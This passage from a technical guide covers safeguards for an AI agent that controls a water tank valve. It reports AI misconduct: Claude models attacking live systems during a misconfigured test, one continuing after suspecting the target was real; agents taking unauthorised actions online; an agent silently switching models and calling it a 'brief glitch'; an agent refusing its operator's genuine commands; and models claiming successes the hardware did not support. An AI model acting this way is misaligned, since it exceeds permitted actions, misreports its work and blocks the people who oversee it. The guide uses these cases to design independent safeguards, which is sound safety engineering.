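When a reading falls outside the limit, the software should close the valve and withdraw the twin's permission to send commands. The twin then becomes a shadow. It still receives readings and makes forecasts that people can compare with the real level, but a local controller does the filling. Ordinary code should make this decision, since an agent might find a plausible explanation for the mismatch and carry on. The twin should also lose control when readings stop arriving, because nobody can then check its predictions.

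Smaller errors take longer to find. A valve that passes 44 litres a minute instead of 40 adds 20 litres too many in five minutes, which may not be noticeable in a single comparison. But if ten night fills in a row end above the prediction, chance is an unlikely cause. If each fill were equally likely to end above or below the prediction, ten in a row would end above it about once in a thousand times (½¹⁰). The fault may be in the sensor instead of the valve, so somebody should check both.

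If the twin calculates a new flow rate from each fill, it may get the rate wrong. If somebody draws 15 litres a minute during a fill, the twin could calculate that the valve passes only 25 litres a minute. To add 200 litres, it would then request eight minutes. If nobody is drawing water, that would bring in 320 litres, enough to take the level from 600 litres past the float switch. The checker's five-minute limit would block the request, but the twin would still be using a false figure. A person should find out why the flow has changed before accepting a new value, and should then change it in the checker as well, because at 55 litres a minute the longest safe fill from 600 litres, rounded down to a whole minute, is three minutes.

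After any work on the valve, the twin should stay a shadow until a test fill agrees with its prediction. A one-minute fill is too short, because a measured rise of 45 to 50 litres could come from either the old flow or the new one. After two minutes with nobody drawing water, the old flow would show a rise of 70 to 90 litres and the new one 100 to 120.

### Keeping tests away from the real valve

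People use simulations to try commands that would be dangerous on real equipment, such as opening a valve when the tank is full. Test commands must therefore be kept from reaching the real valve, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, Berg and colleagues, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describes three tests that had physical effects. In one, testers sent a short message to every address on a live network to find out which machines would answer. A nine-foot robot arm that had been on standby swung round 180 degrees. The person in the room was out of its reach. A similar scan at a chip factory froze a controller and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. At a gas utility, consultants testing the office network strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls, and the utility could not send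 gas through its pipelines for four hours. The report gives no names or dates, so outsiders can't check the details. It recommends scanning a duplicate system and having people standing by who can run the equipment by hand.

A connection can also carry data in a direction its user doesn't expect. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) describes an example from the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. On 7 March 2008, an engineer updated a computer on the plant's office network. The computer monitored data from one of the plant's control systems, so it looked like a shadow. But the new software synchronised data in both directions, and when the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system too. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours.

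The safety systems worked as designed, and the plant's operator said that nobody was in danger. Technicians already knew that data could flow both ways between the two networks but had not fixed this. The engineer did not know what the update would do. Afterwards, the plant's engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

An AI agent can itself mistake a live system for a simulation. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* reports that Anthropic's Claude models attacked real computers during a security test in 2026. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them access to the live internet. One model stole credentials, and another uploaded malicious software that 15 systems downloaded. An older model suspected that its target was real and continued anyway. According to Simmons (2026) in *Anthropic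 AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, Anthropic attributed the incidents to failures in the testing environment. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British safety evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online.

An agent that is told its valve is simulated has less reason to be careful, and if the valve is real, it may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. The older Claude model's behaviour also suggests that an owner can't count on an agent to stop once it suspects the valve is real, so the barrier between the agent and the real valve has to be somewhere the agent can't affect.

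The tank's tests should run in a separate cloud account with its own keys and topics, such as "test/tank-1/valve/request". Separate topics alone are weak protection, because leaving out "test/" once sends the command to the real valve. If the test program's key is valid only in the test account, the live platform rejects the program's connection whatever topic it uses. People often build a test system by copying the live one, including its keys, so the owner should replace those keys before starting the copy.

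Sensor readings need the same separation as commands, because a simulated low level published to the live topic could lead the filling program to open the real valve. If a simulation needs live readings, its key for the live account should let it subscribe to the level but not publish anything. The platform then enforces the one-way flow that the engineer at Hatch assumed.

For the most dangerous tests, the owner should also unplug the valve's coil and connect a small lamp, with its own suitable power supply, to the relay. The lamp then shows when the valve would have opened. Closing the hand valve on the inlet pipe keeps water out if somebody unplugs the wrong cable. Before reconnecting the coil, the owner should restart the controller and check that the lamp stays off, because a command left over from the test could otherwise open the real valve.

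## Keeping the device safe when the cloud, the network or the model fails

Once the coil is reconnected to its relay, the tank again depends on an internet connection, a cloud platform, an AI model and a microcontroller, any of which can stop without warning. The command checker may stop with them. The valve and the parts wired to it then determine whether water flows.

### Choosing a safe state

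A safe state is the condition a device should go into when something fails. For the tank, that is a closed valve, but for an engine's cooling water supply, it is an open one.

It is harder to decide what a lock should do when it fails. A magnetic lock holds a door only while it has power, so a power cut releases it and people can escape from a fire. Other electric locks stay locked without power, which keeps burglars out. Fire officers and shopkeepers may reasonably want different locks on the same door. A mechanical handle on the inside meets most of both needs, because people can leave while the door stays locked from outside. But it doesn't help a paramedic who needs to get in, and a dementia ward may have reasons to stop patients wandering out.

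Switching off a medical fridge isn't safe, and neither is running its compressor nonstop, because most vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C and freezing ruins many of them. The fridge has to keep working under its own thermostat when it can't reach the cloud, and sound an alarm if the temperature leaves that range. In a long power cut it has no safe state, so somebody has to move the vaccines within a few hours.

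The safe state can also change with the season. Switching off a space heater prevents a fire, but in winter it may let the pipes freeze, so a heater for an empty house needs a local thermostat that keeps the room just above freezing.

Many devices keep following their last instruction. That works for a tank controller holding a setpoint of 800 litres, but not for one whose last instruction was "open". The last instruction is a good fallback only if the device could follow it indefinitely without harm.

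### What stopped working on 20 October 2025

When AWS had a major failure at its data centres in Northern Virginia, owners of many cloud-connected products learned how their devices behaved without the cloud. The failure lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

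It began with two copies of a program that updated the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, then ran into long delays. During those delays, the other copy installed an even newer list. The first copy then replaced the newer list with its old one without checking again. A clean-up routine deleted the old list, which left the database with no address. To avoid the same mistake, the tank's checker repeats its checks after an approval.

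The best-known victims were owners of Eight Sleep mattress covers, which heat and cool the bed and can raise the sleeper's back. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some beds stayed at full heat, others got stuck in a sitting position, and one woman had to unplug hers. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) quotes a user whose girlfriend's side went to 110 °F (43 °C) and would not turn down. The covers have built-in temperature buttons, but Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage* explains that these also needed an internet connection.

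The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* records that Eight Sleep's beds reportedly relied on an AI model in the cloud to regulate their temperature, and stayed at their previous settings when they lost access to the model. A temperature that is pleasant for twenty minutes at bedtime may be unbearable for a whole night. Within about two days, Eight Sleep began releasing an "outage mode" that lets the phone app control the bed over Bluetooth. The speed of the fix suggests that the beds could have had local control from the start. BNN Bloomberg noted that one customer had already complained of a similar failure that June.

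Other products failed less dramatically. People couldn't ask Alexa to turn off their lights, according to Engadget's *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20*. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) mentions reports of Ring doorbells not working. The maker of the Litter-Robot, an automatic cat litter box, said the box would keep working apart from delays in the app, but Tom's Guide reported that it did not clean itself.

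Door locks generally did better, because many keep a local copy of the list of people to admit. Pingoru's *Brivo incident* (2025), a copy of a door-access company's status log, shows 23 and a half hours of slow or unavailable web pages but no reports of doors failing to open. According to an earlier maintenance notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Brivo* (2025), the company's door panels keep operating locally when they lose contact with its servers. Customers of Resideo, a home-security company, waited 90 seconds or more to log in to the app, but they could still work their devices by hand and alarms were still sent, according to Pingoru's *Resideo incident* (2025).

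Keycafe runs boxes where people collect keys. During an outage, its boxes dropped offline intermittently for more than 11 hours, according to Pingoru's *Keycafe incident* (2025). Keycafe couldn't tell customers at first because the outage had also hit the provider of its status page. A warning that the cloud has failed should therefore not be sent through the same cloud.

Local copies also have limits. Kisi's *Overview of common emergencies and outages* warns that an internet outage affects people whose credentials its door readers haven't yet stored. Conversely, someone dismissed during an outage can presumably still get in. Watchmark's *Can I still access my facilities if they lose internet* says that codes, badges and Bluetooth still open its doors, and that only unlocking by outside software is certain to fail. An AI agent would normally use that route.

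Owners don't always know which of their devices depend on the cloud. In the user forum thread *Is SmartThings having issues?* (2025), people were puzzled that routines they believed ran inside their homes had stopped, and that devices showed the wrong status. They could have discovered this dependence in advance by unplugging the internet cable for ten minutes.

None of this was new. An AWS failure in December 2021 left thousands of Americans without working fridges, robot vacuums and doorbells, according to The Star's *How Amazon outage left smart homes not so smart after all* (2021). Nor has it stopped. In August 2026, a Google Home outage broke voice commands and routines, and Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive* describes an editor who waited half a minute for a television to turn off. The list in Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages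 Of 2026*, includes several failures of Anthropic's Claude that same month and one of Google's Gemini, so an agent can lose its model while the IoT platform is working normally. (A maker can also close a cloud service for good, which leaves a device without local controls in the same position permanently.)

### Springs, switches and timers

Different parts protect the tank against different failures:

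| What fails | What shuts off the water |
|---|---|
| The power | A spring in the valve |
| Any software, leaving the water too high | The float switch, which cuts the current to the valve |
| The firmware, which hangs with the valve open | A watchdog timer |
| The cloud, the network or the model | A permission to fill that lapses unless something renews it |
| The valve, which jams open | None of these |

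Many cheap motorised valves have no spring to close them, so they stay in whatever position they were in when the power went off. A suitable valve is described as "normally closed" or "spring return".

The float switch is an interlock, a local mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software commands. Its contact is wired in series with the relay and the valve's coil, so current reaches the coil only when both the relay and the float switch are closed. The float switch should be closed at normal water levels and open when the water is high, so that a broken wire also shuts the valve. With the opposite arrangement, a broken wire would disable the switch, and the fault could go unnoticed until there was a flood.

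A plain float switch resets itself when the level drops. If the relay's contacts have welded together, the valve will reopen each time somebody runs a tap, and the tank will stay at around 900 litres for months with only the switch preventing a flood. A latching relay keeps the valve shut until someone presses a button, which also gives them a reason to find out what went wrong.

A watchdog timer counts down and puts the device in its safe state, usually by restarting the microcontroller, unless the firmware resets the timer in time. Programmers sometimes defeat the watchdog by resetting it from a background routine that keeps running while the main program is stuck. The tank's firmware should reset the watchdog only after it has read the level and checked how long the valve has been open. The output pin also has to stay off during a restart, and a resistor costing a few pence can keep it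 off.

The watchdog doesn't detect the loss of the cloud, because the firmware may keep running normally without it. To handle that loss, the owner can use a permission that expires unless it is renewed, often called a lease. Instead of sending "open" and later "close", the application permits the valve to stay open for the next 60 seconds and renews the permission every 20 seconds. If the renewals stop, the valve shuts when the permission expires. This limits how long filling can continue after the sender disappears, whereas a deadline on a command only limits when filling may start.

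If the connection drops immediately after a renewal at 799 litres, the tank gains 40 litres and stops at 839, well below the float switch. A shorter lease would let in less water but would interrupt fills whenever the Wi-Fi faltered. In the experiment on home agents described below, switching networks took 35.7 seconds. If the switch began just before a renewal was due, almost 56 seconds would pass between renewals, leaving just over 4 seconds on the 60-second lease.

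AWS uses leases too, and they prolonged its outage. A management program has to renew a lease with each physical server before it can start new virtual machines there. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so the leases slowly ran out while it was down. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., there were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and restored the last lease at 5:28 a.m., according to AWS. A vendor whose 10,000 tanks all reconnect at once could have the same problem, so each tank should wait a random time before requesting a new lease. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, because an expired lease only prevented changes. A tank whose lease has expired likewise keeps supplying the taps.

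Fallback equipment also needs careful setup. In October 2026, a cable fault cut the mains supply to one of Google's London data centres. Power did not return promptly, and services had problems for about six hours. Haranas reports that Google traced this partly to a misconfigured industrial controller that did not verify both the low voltage and the physical position of a circuit breaker.

### 157 seconds to prevent a flood that takes 150

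Suppose the water has reached 900 litres, the valve is open and nobody is drawing water. The tank overflows in 150 seconds. This is its process safety time from that level. A cloud agent could try to close the valve, or the float switch could do it:

| Step | Cloud agent | Float switch |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next level report | 60 seconds | None |
| Send messages over the network | 2 seconds | None |
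| Wait for the model to choose "close" | 20 seconds | None |
| Wait for a reply to the first command, which gets lost | 30 seconds | None |
| Try again | 30 seconds | None |
| Tip the float and break the circuit | None | 1 second |
| Wait for the valve to close | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 16 seconds |

The 15 seconds allow for a valve that closes slowly to avoid a bang in the pipes. If water enters at full flow throughout that time, the tank spills nearly five litres under the cloud agent's control. At high mains pressure, when 50 litres a minute enter, the tank overflows after 120 seconds and spills about 31 litres. With the float switch, the tank stops filling at about 911 litres in the first case and 913 in the second.

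Even if the cloud agent starts responding earlier, at 800 litres, the water reaches the float switch after 150 seconds, seven seconds before the agent finishes.

The owner could cut the cloud's response time to 87 seconds by making the tank report every 10 seconds and replacing the model with a fixed rule. But safety engineers commonly want a response to finish within half the available time, which is 75 seconds here. The 87-second figure also assumes that only one message is lost. During the AWS outage on 20 October 2025, a program might have had to wait until the afternoon for a response. The cloud can help prevent overfills, but the tank also needs a device on site that can stop one.

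### How often the tank would overflow

If the software overfills the tank twice a year, and the float switch fails once in 100 times it has to act, the expected number of overflows is 2 × 1/100 = 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years. That may be acceptable for one household, though it means an 18 per cent chance of a flood within ten years. A vendor with 10,000 such tanks should expect 200 floods a year.

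The multiplication is valid only if the switch works independently of whatever caused the overfill. Suppose one overfill in ten happens because grit holds the valve open. The float switch cuts the current, but the spring can't close the valve and water keeps flowing. Those cases alone cause a flood every five years, ten times as often as the calculation predicted. A better float switch would make almost no difference. The owner needs a second valve that the switch controls separately, or an overflow pipe that leads to a drain and can carry 50 litres a minute. A pipe has no moving parts, but without an alarm on it the owner may not notice the fault.

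The figure of one in 100 also depends on testing. A float switch mostly sits idle, so it can break without anyone knowing. Suppose it breaks once in 50 years on average and somebody tests it every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the switch is out of order about 1 per cent of the time.

Better software makes these tests more important. Suppose the owner improves the software so that it overfills the tank once in 20 years instead of twice a year. With yearly tests, the tank then floods once in 2,000 years. Without them, the switch breaks after 50 years on average and the next overfill comes some 20 years later, so the tank floods about once in 70 years. That is only a little better than with the old software and no tests, when it flooded about once in 50 years.

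Chemical plants and refineries have a standard for this kind of estimate, IEC 61511. It limits how much protection anyone may claim for an ordinary control system, meaning one not designed to the standard's rules for safety equipment. Each layer of protection in such a system may count as reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten. If the control system itself can start the accident, at most one further layer inside it may count, and that layer must be separate from the part that failed. The standard also forbids assuming that an ordinary control system starts dangerous trouble less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

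IEC 61511 doesn't apply to a household tank, but its limit is a useful guard against overestimating the command checker. If the agent would overfill the tank 20 times a year without the checker, a designer following the standard's approach would count on the checker to stop at most 18 of those overfills. That holds even if the checker stopped 999 of 1,000 bad commands in a test, because the test won't have included a mistyped limit or an outage that also takes down the checker.

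The float switch, at one failure in 100, sits at the top of the standard's lowest grade for safety equipment, which covers reductions of more than ten and up to 100 times. A plant would need failure records and a test schedule to claim that. A cheap switch with neither deserves perhaps a factor of ten, which brings the estimate down from one flood in 50 years to one in five. (The standard reserves these per-demand figures for equipment that has to act at most once a year, so for two overfills a year they are only a rough guide.)

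### A simple controller that can take over

The float switch acts only at the last moment and can only shut the valve. An owner may want something that steps in earlier and keeps the tank supplied. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design for this called Simplex. It has a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simpler one that performs less well but can be verified, and a rule for switching between them. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha's 2001 article, gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had new, sophisticated normal flight controls and a secondary controller that used the older control laws of the 747.

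The rule lets the complex controller act as long as the simple one could still return the system to a safe state afterwards. On the tank, the complex controller is the AI agent and the simple one is a few lines of firmware that fill to a fixed level. If the firmware reads the level every 10 seconds and the valve takes 15 to close, water can enter for 25 seconds after a bad reading, which is up to 21 litres at high pressure. Allowing five litres for sensor error, the simple controller has to take over by 874 litres to keep the water below 900. In practice it would take over a little above 800, since the agent has no reason to fill the tank higher.

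This design lets the owner replace the AI model with a better one without verifying the simple controller again. But it works only while a simple action can still make the device safe, and no such action exists for a fridge with a broken compressor. The switching rule also relies on the level sensor. If the sensor sticks at 600 litres, neither controller is any use and the float switch has to act.

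Control engineers have a more gradual way to keep a system inside its limits, called a control barrier. They define a quantity *h* that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the tank, *h* is the room left below 800 litres. The controller may do anything that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The less room is left, the more slowly the controller may use it up. At the limit *h* is zero, so the room may not shrink at all. It follows that a tank starting with *h*₀ litres of room still has at least *h*₀e^(−αt) after *t* minutes, which is never less than zero.

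If nobody is drawing water, the room h shrinks as fast as water comes in, so the flow may be at most αh. With α = 0.2 per minute, a tank holding 600 litres has 200 litres of room and may fill at 40 litres a minute, the valve's full flow. At 700 litres it may fill at 20 litres a minute, and at 790 litres, at 2 litres a minute. An adjustable valve could keep to this limit.

The tank's valve is either open or shut, so with α = 0.2 it would have to shut at 600 litres, which is far too early. With α = 2, it can stay open until the tank reaches 780 litres, with 20 litres of room left. If the firmware reads the level every 10 seconds and the valve takes 15 seconds to close, at most another 17 litres flow in, and the water stops below 797 litres.

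This tolerates a wrong flow figure much better than a timed command does. When the plumber's work raised the flow to 55 litres a minute, a five-minute fill took the tank to 875 litres. A barrier that still assumed 40 litres a minute would have stopped it at about 803, because it responds to the measured level. Designing for the highest plausible flow would prevent the three-litre overshoot. But the barrier guarantees nothing if the sensor is wrong, and the calculation has to run on the microcontroller because a barrier in the cloud stops working when the connection drops.

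### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-documented case of a cloud AI controlling large equipment is Google's data-centre cooling. In 2016, the company's AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Operators applied the settings themselves, which they found laborious. In 2018, Google announced that the AI now applied the settings itself in several data centres.

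Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picked the best combination that met its safety constraints. It discarded any action if its predictions about that action were too uncertain. It then checked the chosen settings against limits the operators had written, and the data centre's local control system checked them against its own limits before applying any of them.

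If something went wrong, control passed to the conventional rules on site, and operators could take over at any time. Google kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. By Google's own figures, savings in cooling energy compared with its previous practice rose from about 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after some months.

This amounts to a Simplex design with a checker at each end of the connection. It suits cooling because a building warms slowly enough for a five-minute cycle, and because the site already had a working conventional controller. A household rarely has such a controller unless somebody builds one.

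Later results have been more modest. In 2022, DeepMind and Google researchers working with the equipment maker Trane reported energy savings of 9 and 13 per cent in trials at two commercial sites. In 2024, Meta reported that a pilot at its data centres cut fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent. By then, some of DeepMind's engineers had founded Phaidra to sell this kind of control to industry. These systems used models trained on a particular plant or a simulation of it, rather than general language models. CISA and its partners describe a similar pattern, in which predictive models are used close to the equipment and language models mostly in business systems.

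### Where the agent should run

An agent can run in the cloud, on a computer in the home, or partly in each. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, measured some differences between these arrangements on a home system in daily use. Three agents ran on a small desktop computer, a phone and a mini-PC with Home Assistant. They exchanged MQTT messages through a local broker and controlled lights, switches and a few other devices.

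Over 150 commands, the average time from an agent's message to confirmation that a light had changed was 117 milliseconds, and 95 per cent took less than 152. That is quick enough for a local program to notice a bad command while a motorised valve is still turning. But these times exclude how long the model takes to choose the command. That choice usually accounts for most of the delay, as Monov and Myumyun's averages of 5 to 34 seconds for a whole request show.

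In ten minutes of ordinary device traffic, the local system sent nothing outside the home network, while ten requests to a cloud model sent about 65,000 bytes. As Zhan and colleagues partly acknowledge, this comparison makes the local system look better than it is. The agents they list relied on Claude, Gemini and GPT models, which they called over the internet. During an internet outage, such an agent would still be connected to the lights but couldn't make any decisions.

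A fully local agent needs a local model, like the small one in AdaHome, but its software may still switch to a cloud model. This happened without notice when the researchers sent the phone's agent more sensor data than its local model could handle. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch", and the researchers found the switch by examining network traffic. Such a switch is a privacy risk, and also a safety risk if the agent operates a valve, because a model the owner never tested may then control the valve. The software should either refuse to switch or allow the substitute model only to close the valve.

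The phone was also unreachable for 35.7 seconds when it lost Wi-Fi and moved to a USB connection. Restoring the network took nearly all of that time, and reconnecting to the broker took about nine milliseconds. The researchers regard 35.7 seconds as an upper bound because most phones would switch to a mobile network instead, which would probably be faster.

| Arrangement | If the internet fails | Main advantage for the tank | Main weakness |
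|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and model in the cloud | No new commands arrive | The strongest models, and one place to check and record commands | Every reading leaves the home, and every decision needs the connection |
| Agent and model in the home | Filling continues as normal | Readings can stay in the home | Weaker models, and nobody but the owner to secure the broker |
| Model in the cloud, fixed control in the home | The controller holds its last setpoint | A strong model for planning, without depending on it for safety | Two systems to maintain, and faults in either can affect the tank |

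The mixed arrangement is best for most owners, as long as the part in the home can run the tank safely by itself. A local agent that calls a cloud model for every decision can't do that.

Running agents locally doesn't make them secure. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the broker accepted messages with a false sender, replays of old commands, and commands sent directly to safety-critical topics. The remedy, as in the cloud, is to give each agent its own keys and topic permissions. The experiment can't support their conclusion that where an agent runs matters more for security than any protection in the model or its prompt, because they tested only one installation and left out prompt injection and other attacks on the model.

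After the researchers sent a series of forged test messages, the main agent unexpectedly began to treat everything on that channel as suspect and refused genuine commands from its operator. They had to persuade it through a separate messaging app. An ordinary program would not have started refusing commands in this way. If the refused command had been "close the valve", the delay could have flooded a basement. The owner should therefore be able to stop the water without going through the agent, and a wall switch in the valve's own circuit is enough.

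## Testing the whole system before release

The owner should try that wall switch before relying on it, along with every other safeguard. It is cheapest to begin with software that can't spill any water and add real parts one stage at a time:

| Stage | What runs | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | The checker's rules on a laptop, with invented readings | A limit typed as 8,000 instead of 800 | Whether real readings reach the checker |
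| Simulated devices | The agent, checker and platform, with a simulated valve and tank | Wrong units, repeated commands, rules that conflict | Delays and faults that the simulator's author left out |
| Hardware in the loop | The real controller, wired to a simulated tank | Firmware that hangs, or an output pin that comes on during a restart | Grit in the valve, or a float switch that sticks |
| Real device, harmless contents | The real valve and tank, with a hose from the brim to a drain | A slow valve, or a flow that isn't 40 litres a minute | What residents will ask for, and faults that take months to develop |
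| Limited live use | One household, with tight limits and somebody at home | Requests that nobody thought of | Rare failures |

The level rule is simple enough to test completely. With levels from 0 to 1,000 litres and fills of one to five minutes, there are 5,005 combinations, and a laptop can try them all in under a second. The expected answers should come from a separate calculation, because a test that reuses the checker's own code will repeat its mistakes.

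The meaning of "harmless contents" depends on the device. A maker can test a chemical pump with water or run an oven empty. After any change, the owner should go back to the earliest stage the change affects. A new AI model means starting again with simulated devices, while a new valve of the same type needs only another test with the drain hose.

### What a simulated pass is worth

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same smart-light commands in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera watched the lights. All 240 trials passed in the simulator. In 42 of them, the camera showed that the real light had not yet changed when it was checked, a fraction of a second after the command. Every light eventually reached the right state, so the result depended on the timing of the check. If the tank's valve closed half a second late, it would let through an extra third of a litre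 of water, which is too little to matter. The delay would matter if a program read the valve's state too early and sent another command based on that reading.

A second simulator didn't help, because its results matched the first's on every trial that both could evaluate, including 21 that failed on camera.

The real home also had faults that a simulator's author might not think of. About 160 seconds after somebody switched on a television directly, the software still recorded it as off. Opening and closing a door 20 times should have produced 40 events, but the system recorded 85. A checker that counted the tank's openings from events like those would reach the daily limit after less than half the permitted filling.

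At two other sites, Zhan and colleagues found no false passes in the checks they could complete. The software there changed a device's recorded state only after the device confirmed the change. The study covered too few sites to show how common these faults are, but it does show that they depend on how each product reports its state, which an owner can test.

### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller operates a simulated tank. A laptop with an interface board produces the voltage that the level sensor would produce, and reads the output pin that would switch the valve. While the pin is on, the simulated level rises by 40 litres a minute and the board adjusts the voltage to match. The firmware runs exactly as it would on the real tank. The simulated tank takes five minutes to overflow from 800 litres, so the owner could repeat the overflow test fifty times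 in an afternoon without flooding the basement.

*PLCBench* (2026) uses this arrangement with four commercial industrial controllers and four simulated processes. A separate program determines the outcome by applying fixed rules to records that include the state of the simulated process.

That separation matters even more if an AI agent writes the firmware and runs the tests. In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to build radio links using real hardware. Some mistakes can't be seen in the code. For example, a program whose timer is half a per cent off compiles and runs normally, but the receiver rejects its packets. With measuring tools, expert notes and a series of checks, the models completed 79 per cent of the tasks, compared with 54 per cent without them, though each model tried each task only once in each set-up. Without that help, the two smallest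 models made seven claims of success that the hardware didn't support. A test of the tank should therefore measure the output pin or the water level and ignore the agent's own report.

### Two sensible rules that open the valve

Some faults exist only in the combination of rules, and a program can find them without any hardware. Suppose the owner wants the tank to fill only while somebody is at home to notice a leak, and the house has two rules:

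- **Rule A:** when the last person leaves, switch on the hall light to deter burglars.
- **Rule B:** when the hall light comes on, open the tank valve for five minutes, because somebody has come home.

In model checking, a program works through every state that a system can reach and compares each one with a requirement. Here the people are home or away, the light is on or off, and the valve is open or shut, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The requirement is that the valve is never open while nobody is home. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, that is

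□ ¬(nobody home ∧ valve open)

where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The program starts from an ordinary state and follows every possible event:

| State | People | Light | Valve | How the house gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home | Off | Shut | The starting point |
| 2 | Away | Off | Shut | From 1, the last person leaves |
| 3 | Away | On | Shut | From 2, rule A switches on the light |
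| 4 | Away | On | Open | From 3, rule B opens the valve: **forbidden** |
| 5 | Home | On | Shut | From 1, somebody switches on the light |
| 6 | Home | On | Open | From 5, rule B opens the valve |
| 7 | Home | Off | Open | From 6, somebody switches off the light |
| 8 | Away | Off | Open | From 7, the last person leaves: **forbidden** |

The program reports the path 1, 2, 3, 4 as a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the requirement. An owner reading the rules one at a time could easily miss this path, because rule A doesn't mention the valve and rule B doesn't mention whether anyone is home.

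State 8 shows that deleting rule A would not be enough. Somebody could switch the light on, switch it off and go out within five minutes, leaving the valve open. Rule B needs to check that somebody is home, and a new rule has to shut the valve when the last person leaves. Even then, a valve that takes 15 seconds to close will be open briefly in an empty house, so the requirement should allow it, say, 20 seconds to close after the last person leaves.

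The number of states grows quickly as devices are added. Ten devices that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, and a thermostat with 45 settings beside a power meter with 100 levels has 4,500. Model checkers reduce the number by merging values that the rules treat alike. For the tank, it may be enough to distinguish levels below 300 litres, from 300 to 800, and above 800. Long sequences of events are still slow to check. With five apps and ten devices, *IoTSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) took about seven seconds on a laptop to check sequences of six events, almost six hours for ten events and over 23 hours for eleven.

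### What model checkers found in real apps

In 2018, two research groups applied this method to apps for SmartThings, the Samsung platform whose permissions were too broad. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) tested 65 apps against 35 requirements, such as keeping the door locked while nobody is home, and found ten violations in nine apps. (The abstract counts ten different requirements, but the paper's list repeats two.) All nine came from a user forum, and none from Samsung's strictly reviewed official collection.

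The researchers then examined 28 groups of apps that a household might install together, and three of the groups produced eleven more violations. In one of the paper's examples, a fire-safety app opens a water valve to supply the sprinklers. The sprinklers wet the floor, and a leak-detection app mistakes the water for a burst pipe and shuts the valve while the house is burning.

Some violations were intentional. One app sounded an alarm when a flood sensor was dry, and a user explained that he used it to tell when to water his Christmas trees.

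Nguyen and colleagues tested 150 apps in 76 configurations and found 147 violations of 20 requirements. Student volunteers had chosen the settings in 97 of the violations, and the researchers had chosen them in 38. The other 12 appeared only when a device or a message failed. Five of the seven volunteers misunderstood an app meant to control either a heater or an air conditioner, and set it to control both. None of the apps the researchers analysed checked whether a device had carried out its command.

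*IOTGUARD* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) checks each action an app attempts before allowing it to operate a device, much as the checker does for the tank's agent. It caught all 12 violations in a set of deliberately faulty apps. In a simulated home with 29 devices, it blocked 16 unsafe states that 11 of 65 real apps would have caused. It added about 17 per cent to an app's running time.

The apps are obsolete because Samsung has retired the system they ran on. The researchers also chose the requirements and most of the combinations themselves, so their counts don't show how many real homes were unsafe.

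### A language model plays the resident

People do things that no rule covers, such as opening a window while the heating is on. Fuzzing, which means feeding a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks, can imitate this behavior by pressing buttons at random. *From Ideal to Real* instead uses a language model to imitate it.

The researchers simulated a one-room home with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner and a window, and used real outdoor weather from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, they gave the model the time, the temperature, the humidity and the state of each device, and asked how it would set the devices. Every minute, a separate program checked ten requirements, such as never having the heater and the air conditioner on at the same time.

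When nobody touched the devices, the home violated four of the ten requirements, and only rarely. When a language model acted as the resident, violations of all ten became more frequent. The most common were temperatures and humidity outside the permitted range and a window left open while the resident was away. The home without a resident had the most violations in cold months, while the homes with one had more in hot months and also a peak in January. A test that covers only a week in spring could miss these seasonal increases.

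It is hard to tell how good this method is. The study compared three models from 2023 with one another and with an empty home, but not with random button-pressing, Soteria or IotSan. Almost any resident would cause more rule violations than occur in an empty home, so the increase doesn't show that a language model finds more faults than a simpler tester would.

Some of the violations may also come from errors by the models. A worked example given to them has the room at 0 °C in one line and already at 16 °C in another. A sequence that ends in an unsafe state is worth investigating whatever caused it, but the violation rates shouldn't be used to predict how people will behave.

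*Simulating the Resident* (2026) describes a related approach in which language models write daily routines for imaginary residents and real devices carry them out. So far it is only a proof of concept. For the tank, a simulated resident would be most useful for sending the agent vague or contradictory requests. The owner would record any that bring the water close to a limit.

### What a proof covers

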